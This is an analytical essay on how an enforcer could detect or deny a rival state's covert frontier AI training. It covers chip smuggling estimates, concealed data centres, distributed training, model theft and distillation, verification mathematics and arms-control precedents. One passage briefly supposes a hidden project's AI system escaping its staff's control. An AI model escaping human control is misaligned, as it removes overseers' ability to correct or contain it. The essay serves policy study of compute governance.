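Chip accounting starts at the factory, so it could reveal a hidden project before anyone had found the building. In Baker and colleagues' version, inspectors check the location and owner of a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction. The sample can be small. If a country has declared 2 million chips and secretly moved 100,000 of them (5%) to a hidden site, an inspector who asks to see 100 chips at random has only about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of picking none of the missing ones. This assumes that the chips carry identifiers that are hard to fake and that the country lets the inspector in.

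The larger gap is chips that never reach the register. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company. Another 1.12 million were in China, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Even the low end would be enough for several sites like the one in the example.

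China also obtains chips by smuggling, because the United States has restricted exports of the best ones since October 2022. IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an early study, found only limited smuggling. A late-2023 analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, also judged the volume fairly low but predicted it would grow.

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The estimate comes from many simulations of two smuggling routes, with the uncertain inputs varied each time. In the first, shell companies buy small batches from resellers abroad and send them on. In the second, smugglers set up real cloud-computing companies as fronts, order in bulk and divert part of each order. As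 a check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s if the sellers were telling the truth.

The most detailed estimate of chip diversion so far is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which covers 2024 and 2025 and uses two methods. The first starts from indictments and news investigations, which describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing. The researchers discounted the doubtful cases and scaled up the rest, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of the traffic, and reached a median of 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the likely number of vendors in China by the likely sales of each and allowed for chips that bypass vendors, which gave 700,000. Combining the two results gave 660,000. The detection rate is the weakest input because nobody has measured it for chips, so the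 researchers used tax evasion and corporate fraud as guides.

Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, made another estimate by projecting CNAS's 2024 figure forward to 2025. Epoch AI's method is also partly based on CNAS's, so the rough agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems.

| Estimate | Period | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range | Sites of 100,000 |
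|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 | 1 (0.1–6) |
| Zakaria | 2024–25 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 4.5 (2–13) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | 6.6 (3–16) |

These chips would fill several secret sites only if somebody had collected them. Much of the trade seems to be in small lots. One vendor told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. But two alleged diversions were each large enough to fill a site. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company. Epoch AI converts that sum to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. Journalists have reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. That shortfall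 would amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Courts have yet to test most such allegations, and the chips may have gone to many buyers.

Customs records offer a separate check that needs nobody's permission. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Trade records can disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, so the gap is only a reason to investigate.

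Many Chinese buyers have not tried hard to hide their purchases. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, and C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) draws on Chinese procurement contracts from as recently as January 2026. A secret state programme would not leave contracts where foreign researchers could read them, so the estimates may be least reliable for such a programme, which is the buyer an enforcer would most want to find.

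### Chips that China makes for itself

Export records don't cover chips made and used in the same country, but Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI thinks that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall from under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1% by 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, Epoch AI calculates that the company would produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia.

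Huawei's limited production makes it hard for China to match the United States overall, but it does not prevent China from setting aside enough chips for one hidden site. For every 10 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia ships, 4% is 400,000, enough for four sites the size of the example. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, including computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. At the central estimate, a secret site of that size would need less than 4% of the computing China already uses.

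Domestic chips would make the site easier to see because they need more power for the same computing. Horinger needs 170 MW for 81,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, 100,000 would need about 210 MW, 40% more than if the site used H100s. But American records may cover a shrinking share of China's chips. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reports that Washington has approved the sale of some advanced chips to Chinese companies but that Beijing has not allowed its AI companies to buy them. If Beijing keeps that policy, an enforcer will have to estimate more of China's total from the output of Chinese factories, which it knows much less about.

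### Underground, underwater and in orbit

Burying a data centre hides its roof and fans from satellites, but the site must still get rid of its heat. A 150 MW site that warmed river water by 10 °C would need about 3.6 cubic metres of water per second. The builders would also have to dispose of the excavated rock and bring in power. An enforcer might well notice the digging without knowing its purpose. Scher and Thiergart warn that the methods for detecting underground construction may not on their own distinguish a data centre from other underground projects.

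Teague and colleagues examined whether a rival could put the 100,000 chips on the seabed. Undersea cables already carry far more than 150 MW, and the water would cool the chips, but repairs would be difficult. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour, and many routine repairs, such as unplugging and reseating a network connector, have to be done by hand. The owner could install many spare parts and connections instead, but this would take a lot of money and time.

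Existing underwater data centres are tiny by comparison. Microsoft ran 864 servers off Orkney for two years and fewer than 1% of them failed, but it has since ended the programme. The Chinese company Highlander opened a site near Shanghai in May 2026 that was operating at 2.3 MW and is not completely submerged.

Teague and colleagues think thermal satellites would be unlikely to find a large underwater data centre once it was running, except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones would be slightly more likely to detect it, but analysts might not be able to identify the sound. The risk of discovery would be greatest during construction, because the shipyards that can make the pressure hulls are few and conspicuous. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships worldwide can lay the power cable, and outsiders can in principle track them by their transponders. These obstacles would not rule out a Chinese underwater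 site, because China has the shipyards and a reason to accept the expense. Teague and colleagues still consider an underground site, or one disguised as ordinary industry, more likely.

Orbit is a poor place to hide a large data centre. NSDPI's *Evaluating Space-Based Data Center Architectures* (2026), from the University of Virginia, lists continuous solar power and physical separation among the attractions of putting computers in space, but neither makes them hard to see. Solar panels that turn 30% of sunlight into electricity would have to cover about 0.37 square kilometres to supply 150 MW, well over a hundred times the area of the panels on the International Space Station. Every launch would also be visible.

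Disguising a data centre as an industrial site takes much less engineering. A rival could take over a closed smelter, keep its substation and electricity contract, and install the chips in the old halls. It could also use a data centre that is already publicly known. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 633 large and very large data centres in China in 2023, most of which presumably do ordinary work. If one of them started training a forbidden model, satellite images would show nothing unusual.

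The enforcer needs an informant on the staff or access to the computers to detect a data centre hidden that way. A lead of several months in model capability would help it sift images and intercepted messages, but a lead in espionage and cyber operations would help more.

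## Could a rival do without a large data centre?

A search for a hidden data centre could fail because the rival may not need one. The rival could divide the training among smaller sites, rent chips in other countries, or copy someone else's model. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given capability, and over several years that may matter more than the other three.

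### Spreading the run over many sites

In ordinary training, each group of chips works on its own share of the data, and after every step the groups combine their corrections so that they all hold the same weights. This takes a lot of network traffic. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that computers with household internet connections would need 5,000 years to train a model with 671 billion weights this way.

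*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies that link several of their own data centres and communities that pool computers over the internet. The companies can simply lay more cable. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights across two data centres about 1,000 km apart and kept over 96% of the speed of a single site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a far larger run that would draw 10 GW across 23 American sites. The fibre network would add less than 1% to the cost of construction, and at worst the run would take 105 days instead of 100. But each site would draw at least 300 MW, twice as much as the 100,000-chip site that the rival was trying to hide, so this method would help with a shortage of electricity but not with concealment. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator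 AI clusters* reports that Google, Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment for linking distant sites. As this becomes normal commercial practice, an enforcer will be able to infer little about an owner's intentions from a cable between two data centres.

Smaller sites with ordinary connections have to exchange updates less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Google researchers published in 2023. Each site receives a full copy of the model and its own share of the data, and trains alone for up to 500 steps. It then sends out the difference between its new and starting weights. The sites average these differences, update the shared model and begin again. Exchanging updates once every 500 steps cuts the traffic 500-fold with only a small loss of quality. Developers can also compress the updates. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) made theirs more than 146 times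 smaller by sending mainly the largest changes and saving the rest for later rounds.

The copies drift apart while they train alone, so some of the work is wasted, and the waste grows with the number of copies. Epoch AI reports that a run split across eight sites needs 1.5 times as much compute as a run at one site to get the same result. If every further eightfold increase in sites multiplies the compute needed by 1.5 again, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much as one. By that rule, a rival that split its 100,000 chips among 20 sites would need about 1.8 times as much compute, and the run would take about 260 days instead of 145. Each site would draw about 7.5 MW, which is below the 10 MW at which satellites reliably detect data centres. Nobody has publicly tried training this way at anything near that scale.

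Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, came from the largest training run over the internet, according to its developers in March 2026. The run used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the compute used by the run in the example. In their own comparison, Lidin and colleagues found the model roughly level with Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, though they acknowledge that the two models' data and training methods differed. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Llama, and 80.6% on a test of common sense, against 84.3%. *Agora* (2026) describes a smaller run on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards, whose owners could join or leave at any time. It took 40 days to train a model with 8.6 billion weights, at 63% of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster.

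Google's results are more relevant to a well-funded state. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that the company trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over connections readily available to data centres. In Google's tests of the method, models averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% with conventional training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) explains that the system updates the shared model as soon as a minimum number of sites have sent their results, so the others keep working if one fails. The engineers designed this to handle broken chips, but it would also help a training run survive the loss of a site to sabotage.

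Epoch AI finds that training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held. It considers the method technically feasible at frontier scale but doubts that these runs will catch up this decade, mainly because volunteers and small companies may not be able to gather enough chips. A state that already owns the chips doesn't have that problem.

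Splitting a training run across many small sites would raise a state's costs and make secrecy harder. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about three times as much on very small, scattered sites as in one place. Increasing the scattered run to 10²⁶ FLOP would raise hardware spending more than a hundredfold, from about $31 million to $3.8 billion. These figures extrapolate from experiments with at most 16 copies of fairly small models, and Rahman reports substantial uncertainty above 10²⁶ FLOP. More sites also mean more purchases, more installers and more people who might talk. A few dozen medium-sized sites therefore look like a better choice for a state than thousands of tiny ones.

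### Renting chips abroad

A rival can also rent chips in other countries. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres. The rented share of ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is uncertain, but a tenth would be 280,000, nearly three times what the example needs.

A cloud provider knows which account is paying, how many chips the customer is using and for how long. It can also measure the chips' power use and the data going in and out. It doesn't normally inspect what the customer is computing, and a front company can hide who the customer is. Even so, thousands of chips running at full capacity for months look different from a service whose demand falls at night. The host government can see whatever it requires the provider to report.

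*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a customer could divide a run among several providers to keep each part below the reporting threshold, much as money launderers split up bank deposits. This would work better for small runs than for large ones. A rival that divided 100,000 chips among ten providers would still be a very large customer of each, and training across separate sites would be less efficient. The paper also quotes the internet scholar Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control over the world's computers. His argument is persuasive if the aim is to stop every small run, but much less so if the aim is to stop a run that needs tens of thousands of specialised chips.

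Chips that a rival rents abroad are in one respect easier to deny than chips at home, because the host can switch them off without an attack. Getting the host to do so depends on diplomacy and commercial pressure, and a leader in AI may have a lot of influence of either kind or very little. If the host refuses, the enforcer's remaining options involve sabotage or force in a third country.

### Copying somebody else's model

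Unlike all these methods, theft doesn't involve a long training run, so the enforcer has no run to find. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. A connection of one gigabit per second can carry that in about four and a half hours, and the thief gets the leader's capability as of that day. If Barnett and Scher are right that developers guard their secrets poorly, a leader can lose a lead of many months in one night. The leader's best protection is security at its own laboratories, which neither spying on the rival nor having a stronger model automatically provides.

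Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can take them back. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which a hidden site with 2,800 H100s would need about 13 months to perform. The site's staff can instead download the model and train it further for purposes its developer would have refused to support.

A rival can also distil a model that it can only query, by training its own on the answers to a large number of questions. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, or fragment of text. If the rival starts with an open model of 70 billion weights and collects 100 billion tokens of answers, it needs

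6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹¹ = 4.2 × 10²² FLOP

The 2,800 chips could do this in about ten hours. Collecting the answers is harder, because the developer can watch for accounts that ask suspiciously many questions. The student model may also learn the teacher's style better than its skill. No one can distil a model that its developer keeps to itself, so a leader could protect its most dangerous models by not selling access to them, but it would lose revenue that helps pay for its next model.

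### When does training end?

Denial is easiest to plan when training is one long run with a clear beginning and end, as in a model's initial training on text. But developers now put much of their compute into reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model makes many attempts at tasks that can be graded and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the successful ones.

Making the attempts is inference, the same process as answering customers, so a data centre whose owner says it is serving customers may be improving a model. This work is also easier to spread out than initial training, because the chips that make the attempts can use a version of the model that is a few updates old. Epoch AI describes a project, INTELLECT-2, in which these chips used four times as much compute as the ones that updated the weights.

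This has already weakened controls on chips. In 2025 IFP, a Washington think tank, pointed out that Nvidia's H20 was slow at training but 20% faster at inference than the restricted H100. American rules, which then mostly allowed companies to sell the H20 to China, were written when inference played a small part in making a frontier model.

Using more compute to run a model can also make up for using less to train it, since a model that works longer on a problem often does better. A rival might stop training at a level the enforcer considers safe, then reach the dangerous level by running the model with more compute.

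The enforcer still benefits from keeping a rival's data centres small, because running a model takes chips too. A rival with 2,800 chips can run only about 1/36 as many copies of a stolen model as it could with 100,000. That would seriously limit its ability to automate its research or conduct thousands of cyber operations at once, but it would matter little if a few copies were enough to do the damage.

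### How fast does the necessary cluster shrink?

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor *r* each year, the number of chips needed for a run of the same length is

chips after *t* years = 100,000 ÷ *r*ᵗ

If the number of chips needed falls threefold each year, 100,000 chips become about 11,000 after two years, or about 2,800 if it falls sixfold each year. Those smaller clusters would draw roughly 17 MW and 4 MW, compared with 150 MW for the original site.

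Rahman takes the 3x figure from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in January 2025 that the rate was about 4x a year. Rahman also assumes 1.5x for a world where a treaty restricts research.

| Fall per year | Basis | Chips after two years | Time until 10,000 chips are enough |
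|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | Rahman's assumption under a treaty | 44,000 | 5.7 years |
| 1.8x | Ho and colleagues, slow end | 30,000 | 3.9 years |
| 3x | Ho and colleagues, central, rounded | 11,000 | 2.1 years |
| 4x | Amodei's guess | 6,000 | 1.7 years |
| 5.3x | Ho and colleagues, fast end | 3,600 | 1.4 years |
| 6x | A faster case, for illustration | 2,800 | 1.3 years |

The last column matters because a site with about 10,000 H100s is the smallest that satellites can reliably detect. Depending on the rate, an enforcer that relies on satellites has between about 15 months and nearly six years before a rival can reach the same capability on a site the enforcer would probably miss.

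The rate is uncertain partly because it depends on the task. OpenAI found that for image recognition the compute needed halved only every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. The developers with the best methods now publish little about them or about the compute they use, so outsiders have to infer both. Some of the measured progress may come from better data, including answers from stronger models. Some improvements may also pay off mainly in very large runs, in which case a hidden project with few chips would gain less than the average suggests. The project would also have to learn about the improvements, although ideas are easier to smuggle than chips.

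An enforcer that slows AI progress everywhere also makes small, slow projects more worthwhile for its rivals. A developer gains nothing from a very long training run if a rival who starts later, with better chips and algorithms, will finish first. Rahman calculates that this limits a sensible run to about four and a half months at today's pace, but that the limit would be about two years under a treaty that slowed progress. A two-year run needs only about a fifth as many chips as a 145-day run.

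### Does it matter if the rival reaches only yesterday's level?

The leader improves as well. If frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold a year, then after two years the leader's largest run will have 25 × 9 = 225 times the effective compute of the original one. The rival with 11,000 hidden chips will only just have matched the original, and to keep up it would have to build sites that are easy to see.

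This is a good reply when the danger comes from the rival being ahead or nearly level. A two-year-old system for finding software flaws is much less useful against a country that has used newer ones to repair its software. A state that wants to use AI to disarm its enemies needs better AI than they have, as well as large factories. Against dangers like these, the enforcer can ignore small projects and concentrate on the big ones. A bigger lead in model capability makes it safer to miss a project.

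The reply fails when a system becomes dangerous at a fixed level of capability. A model that can guide a small team through making a pandemic virus can still do so after the leader has built a better model. The leader's progress helps only if the leader has already turned it into vaccines, detection and other defences. The same is partly true of loss of control. A stronger model in another country doesn't improve a hidden project's precautions or make its system easier for its staff to control. The leader might be able to contain a weaker system that escaped, but it would need AI that it could itself control.

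For these dangers, an undetected project remains a threat however far ahead the leader is, and the number of possible projects grows as the computing requirement falls. At the $25,000 per H100 that Rahman uses, the chips for the original run cost $2.5 billion, which restricts it to governments and very large companies. If the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, about 1,200 chips, costing roughly $31 million, will be enough after four years. An enforcer that began by watching one rival state would then have to watch many companies and private groups, including some in its own country.

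## Why is it harder to prove that no secret project exists than to hide one?

Finding one hidden data centre would prove that a rival is breaking a ban on dangerous training runs. But no number of clean inspections can prove that the rival is complying, because there is always somewhere the inspectors have not looked. A government with no secret project therefore has to satisfy the enforcer about the whole country, which is harder than hiding a single site.

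An empty search is still evidence, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, can be used to calculate how strong that evidence is. Suppose the enforcer thinks there is a 10% chance that the rival has a covert project, and that a search would find such a project 80% of the time. The search can come back empty because it missed a real project (probability 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02) or because no project existed (0.90).

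Chance of a project after an empty search = 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.90) = 2.2%

A second search of the same quality would cut this to 0.4%, but only if it had a fresh chance of finding whatever the first one missed. Often it would not. A data centre that looks like a smelter in one satellite image will look like a smelter in the next. If a quarter of possible projects are invisible to every method the enforcer has, then even an endless search leaves a chance of

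0.025 ÷ (0.025 + 0.90) = 2.7%

| Empty searches | Start at 10%, all projects findable | Start at 10%, a quarter invisible | Start at 50%, a quarter invisible | Start at 90%, a quarter invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| One | 2.2% | 4.3% | 29% | 78% |
| Two | 0.4% | 3.0% | 22% | 72% |
| Three | 0.1% | 2.8% | 20% | 70% |
| No limit | 0% | 2.7% | 20% | 69% |

The probability an enforcer assigns to a secret project before searching matters more than the number of searches. Nobody can measure that probability or the share of secret projects that searches can't detect, so the enforcer has to guess both from what it thinks of the rival.

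### A secret project has to stay hidden from everyone

The rival, however, has to escape every method of detection at once. Suppose the enforcer has five channels (satellite images, chip accounts, electricity records, intercepted messages and informants), each with a 30% chance of exposing the project. If the channels are independent, the project escapes all five with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Together they expose it about 83% of the time, slightly more often than the single search that works 80% of the time.

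Some pairs of channels are plausibly independent, such as a customs clerk who notices odd shipments and an engineer who talks too much. But a state that is good at hiding one kind of evidence tends to be good at hiding the others. Suppose half of all possible projects belong to careless governments and half to careful ones, and each channel has a 50% chance of detecting a careless government's project but only a 10% chance of detecting a careful one's. The average is still 30%, but the chance that a project escapes all five channels rises to about 31%, and for a careful government it is 59%. Channels can also help one another, as when an informant tells analysts which building to photograph.

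The Soviet biological weapons programme is a discouraging precedent. It employed tens of thousands of people, in breach of a treaty Moscow had signed in 1972. In 1979 a suspicious outbreak of anthrax killed dozens of people near one of its sites. Western governments suspected a good deal but did not learn how large the programme was until a senior scientist defected in 1989. The same security services watched the staff, the buildings and the suppliers, so all three failed together as sources of information for more than a decade.

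### Moscow, Baghdad and Pretoria

Cold War negotiators had to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three visits a year and the Americans asked for seven (Daley, *Proving the Negative*, 2026).

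Suppose seismographs recorded 70 ambiguous tremors a year and inspectors picked among them at random. If one of the 70 was a secret test, seven visits would have had a 10% chance of finding it and three visits about 4%. If ten were tests, seven visits would have had a 68% chance of finding at least one, and three visits 37%. Neither seven nor three visits could have ruled out a single test, though seven would have made a long series of tests quite risky. Daley treats both numbers of visits as political judgments about how much doubt each government could accept. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty wording, and the talks failed to produce a complete ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspectors.

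Suspicion of Iraq was much higher from the start, for good reason. Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the country's declared nuclear sites but missed a large secret programme to enrich uranium. After the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons under inspection. Iraq hid some of them, then destroyed much of what it had hidden in the summer of 1991, without inspectors present or full records. Its later denials that it still had such weapons were largely true but almost impossible to check. Inspectors could dig up pieces of missiles, but they couldn't measure how much anthrax Iraq had poured away eleven years earlier.

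Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. By mid-March 2003 the UN team had carried out more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites without finding stockpiles, and the IAEA had reported no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the UN team, warned the Security Council against assuming that weapons existed because Iraq couldn't account for them. The United States and Britain led an invasion that month. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and found only scattered leftovers from before 1991.

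The last column of the table gives a rough idea of the problem. A government that starts out 90% sure that a secret project exists, and thinks a quarter of such projects are undetectable, will still be about 70% sure after any number of empty searches. Whether Washington reasoned this way is debatable. If it had decided on war for other reasons, as many critics believe, no inspection could have changed its mind.

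South Africa came much closer to proving that it was hiding nothing. It had secretly built six nuclear bombs and started a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk's government dismantled them, joined the NPT in July 1991 and disclosed the programme publicly in March 1993. It gave the IAEA wide access to sites, records and people who had worked on the programme. Inspectors compared the enrichment plant's old operating records with the uranium that remained, and used those records to resolve an apparent discrepancy. The agency reported finding no indication that the declared inventory was incomplete, but it did not claim to know that nothing was missing.

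South Africa wanted to convince the world that it had given up its nuclear weapons, and inspectors could check by accounting for its uranium. When inspectors lose track of enriched uranium, as they did in Iran in 2025, a state's goodwill alone can't fill the gap in the record. A state that had ended a secret AI project could show inspectors its chips and their purchase records, but it would have great trouble proving that it had deleted every copy of the model's weights, which fit on a few disks.

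### Why an innocent government might refuse inspectors

South Africa could open its sites partly because it had few secrets left there to protect. Most governments have more to lose. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is why arms control is so rare. Each side must see enough to catch a violation in time, but must not see so much that it gains an advantage in a future war. An agreement is possible only if

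transparency needed to catch cheating ≤ transparency the inspected state can safely allow

Vaynman develops the argument in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). If two states agree to keep a weapon out of their military bases, for example, they may have to reveal where the bases are, which gives each side a list of targets. Some of the extra information is avoidable, such as what an inspector notices on the way to the building. But American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included intelligence staff, and both governments quietly tolerated this.

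Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's cases. Saddam Hussein had reason to obstruct inspectors even after he had destroyed his weapons, because what they learned about his guards and palaces could help his enemies kill him. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services. An innocent government may therefore behave much like a guilty one. Suppose 90% of governments with a secret project would refuse an inspection, but so would 60% of those without one. An enforcer who had put the chance of a secret project at 10% should then raise it only to about 14% after a refusal.

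States can avoid the trade-off when they can check compliance from outside, since satellites collect the same pictures with or without a treaty. Where that isn't enough, Vaynman thinks the best hope is a monitoring tool that both sides can limit and whose collected data the inspected state can confirm. But the inspecting state may have to explain how its equipment works, which it may also regard as a secret.

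Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, applies this to a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China each declare every training run above a certain size and let the other monitor it. To check that a run stayed within its declared limits, a monitor might ask how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what data passes between them. The monitor could use the answers to work out how quickly the other country can mobilise computing power, which sites do military work and how its best laboratory trains models. Even brief summaries might reveal a laboratory's timetable once analysts combined them with power data, satellite images and hiring records. The monitoring side can also store whatever it receives and analyse it later with better AI.

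Daley expects a feedback loop in which a government that fears espionage restricts access, leaving the other side uncertain. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use that uncertainty to demand stricter proof, which requires more access and increases the fear of espionage. During the test-ban debate, opponents pointed out that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This method could work, but they relied on the assumptions most favourable to a cheat. Every advance in distributed training could give opponents of an AI agreement a similar argument.

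Daley's main remedy is to design the monitoring to show whether a state is complying and reveal as little else as possible, with evidence the inspected state can audit. Cryptography may help. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of extra information in six narrow tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that the approach would work against a hostile state.

Daley's bargain also works only if neither side expects a small, temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly. A leading state that expects a monopoly has little reason to let a rival monitor its laboratories. It might demand access to the rival's laboratories without offering any in return, but the rival would then expose its secrets to the state most likely to attack it.

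### What inspectors could do with permission

Two detailed proposals assume that the United States and China both agree to inspections. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, drafted one of them in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Governments would use chip accounting, compulsory reports, electricity data, intelligence and whistleblowers to find existing chips, and would monitor those chips and all new ones. Inspectors could demand to see suspicious sites. They could also interview researchers, because the draft would ban research that leads towards superintelligence.

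A limit that low is hard to verify. At the chip speed and efficiency used earlier, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days. They would draw about 1.5 MW, far less than satellites can reliably detect. They would also make up only about one in 20,000 of the world's frontier AI chips, too small a share for any realistic count to show that they were missing.

The low limit also gives inspectors a margin of safety. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so someone who secretly ran 1,000 chips for a month would use a quarter of the compute used to train a model that anyone can already download. A project aimed at superintelligence would presumably need many more chips, and the ban on research is meant to keep better algorithms from reducing that number. MIRI's researchers think the scheme would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but they concede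 that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will for it does not exist.

The other proposal is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, published in July 2026. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, *AI 2040*, American and Chinese leaders delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They take joint control of the chip supply, trace the existing chips, and move them to licensed data centres where each side can audit the other. In the blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, says the team expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in data centres too large to hide and sales records lead to many of the rest. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with the project's leader,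 Daniel Kokotajlo, give a similar figure of about 99% of AI compute in large data centres that governments could declare. They put the initial cost of the equipment in the single-digit billions of dollars.

Alexander presents the 98.5% as a share of China's chips, but the research behind the plan seems to measure diverted chips as a share of the *world's* AI compute. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes its estimate, with 80% confidence, that China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of world compute if it started a year before the deal. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research organisation Forethought, puts China's share of world compute before the deal at 8%. If all the diverted chips came from that share, China would be hiding between about 1% and 17.5% of its own chips, and at the upper end the Americans could inspect only about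 82% of them.

The covert project's size relative to the open ones matters more for the race itself, and the plan has a stronger argument on that measure. In the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of them are doing AI research, so the covert project has about 1/200 of the open projects' research compute. Forethought reports the planners' rule of thumb that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If that rule also holds in reverse, a project with 1/200 of the compute would be about 40 times slower. With 2.8 million chips, or 1.4% of the world's total, it would need about 12 years to do what the open projects could have done in one. Alexander gives the team's estimate as somewhat more than a decade.

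The estimate is less certain than the arithmetic suggests. The plan requires laboratories to publish their research, so a covert project would learn about new algorithms as soon as everybody else. The planners hope to limit this advantage by getting most of their progress from additional compute, which a small hidden site couldn't match. This approach would fail if someone found a much more efficient algorithm, a possibility readers raised in the discussion of *AI 2040*. The planners acknowledge "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and say team members had different intuitions.

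Forethought is more worried about the data centres that inspectors already know about. Under Plan A, the world's compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 while the two governments held software back. If one of them then broke the deal inside its licensed sites, an intelligence explosion that would once have taken a year might take two weeks, so inspectors would have to detect the breach within days. The plan tries to compensate by placing each country's data centres where the other could destroy them, America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada, and by having the chips stop working unless the other side keeps sending permission. But a government that feared a sudden breach might move first, and one that discovered a breach might hesitate to destroy both countries' data centres. Kokotajlo and his colleagues give anything like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening.

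### Would a signatory cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, write that Beijing "intends to cheat" on AI arms control. In their view, American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. China is also behind in models and chips, so it would gain from any agreement that slowed the leader down. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet record on arms control. They also call verification against an adversary almost impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign. They say that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing this last argument, but the argument still deserves an answer.

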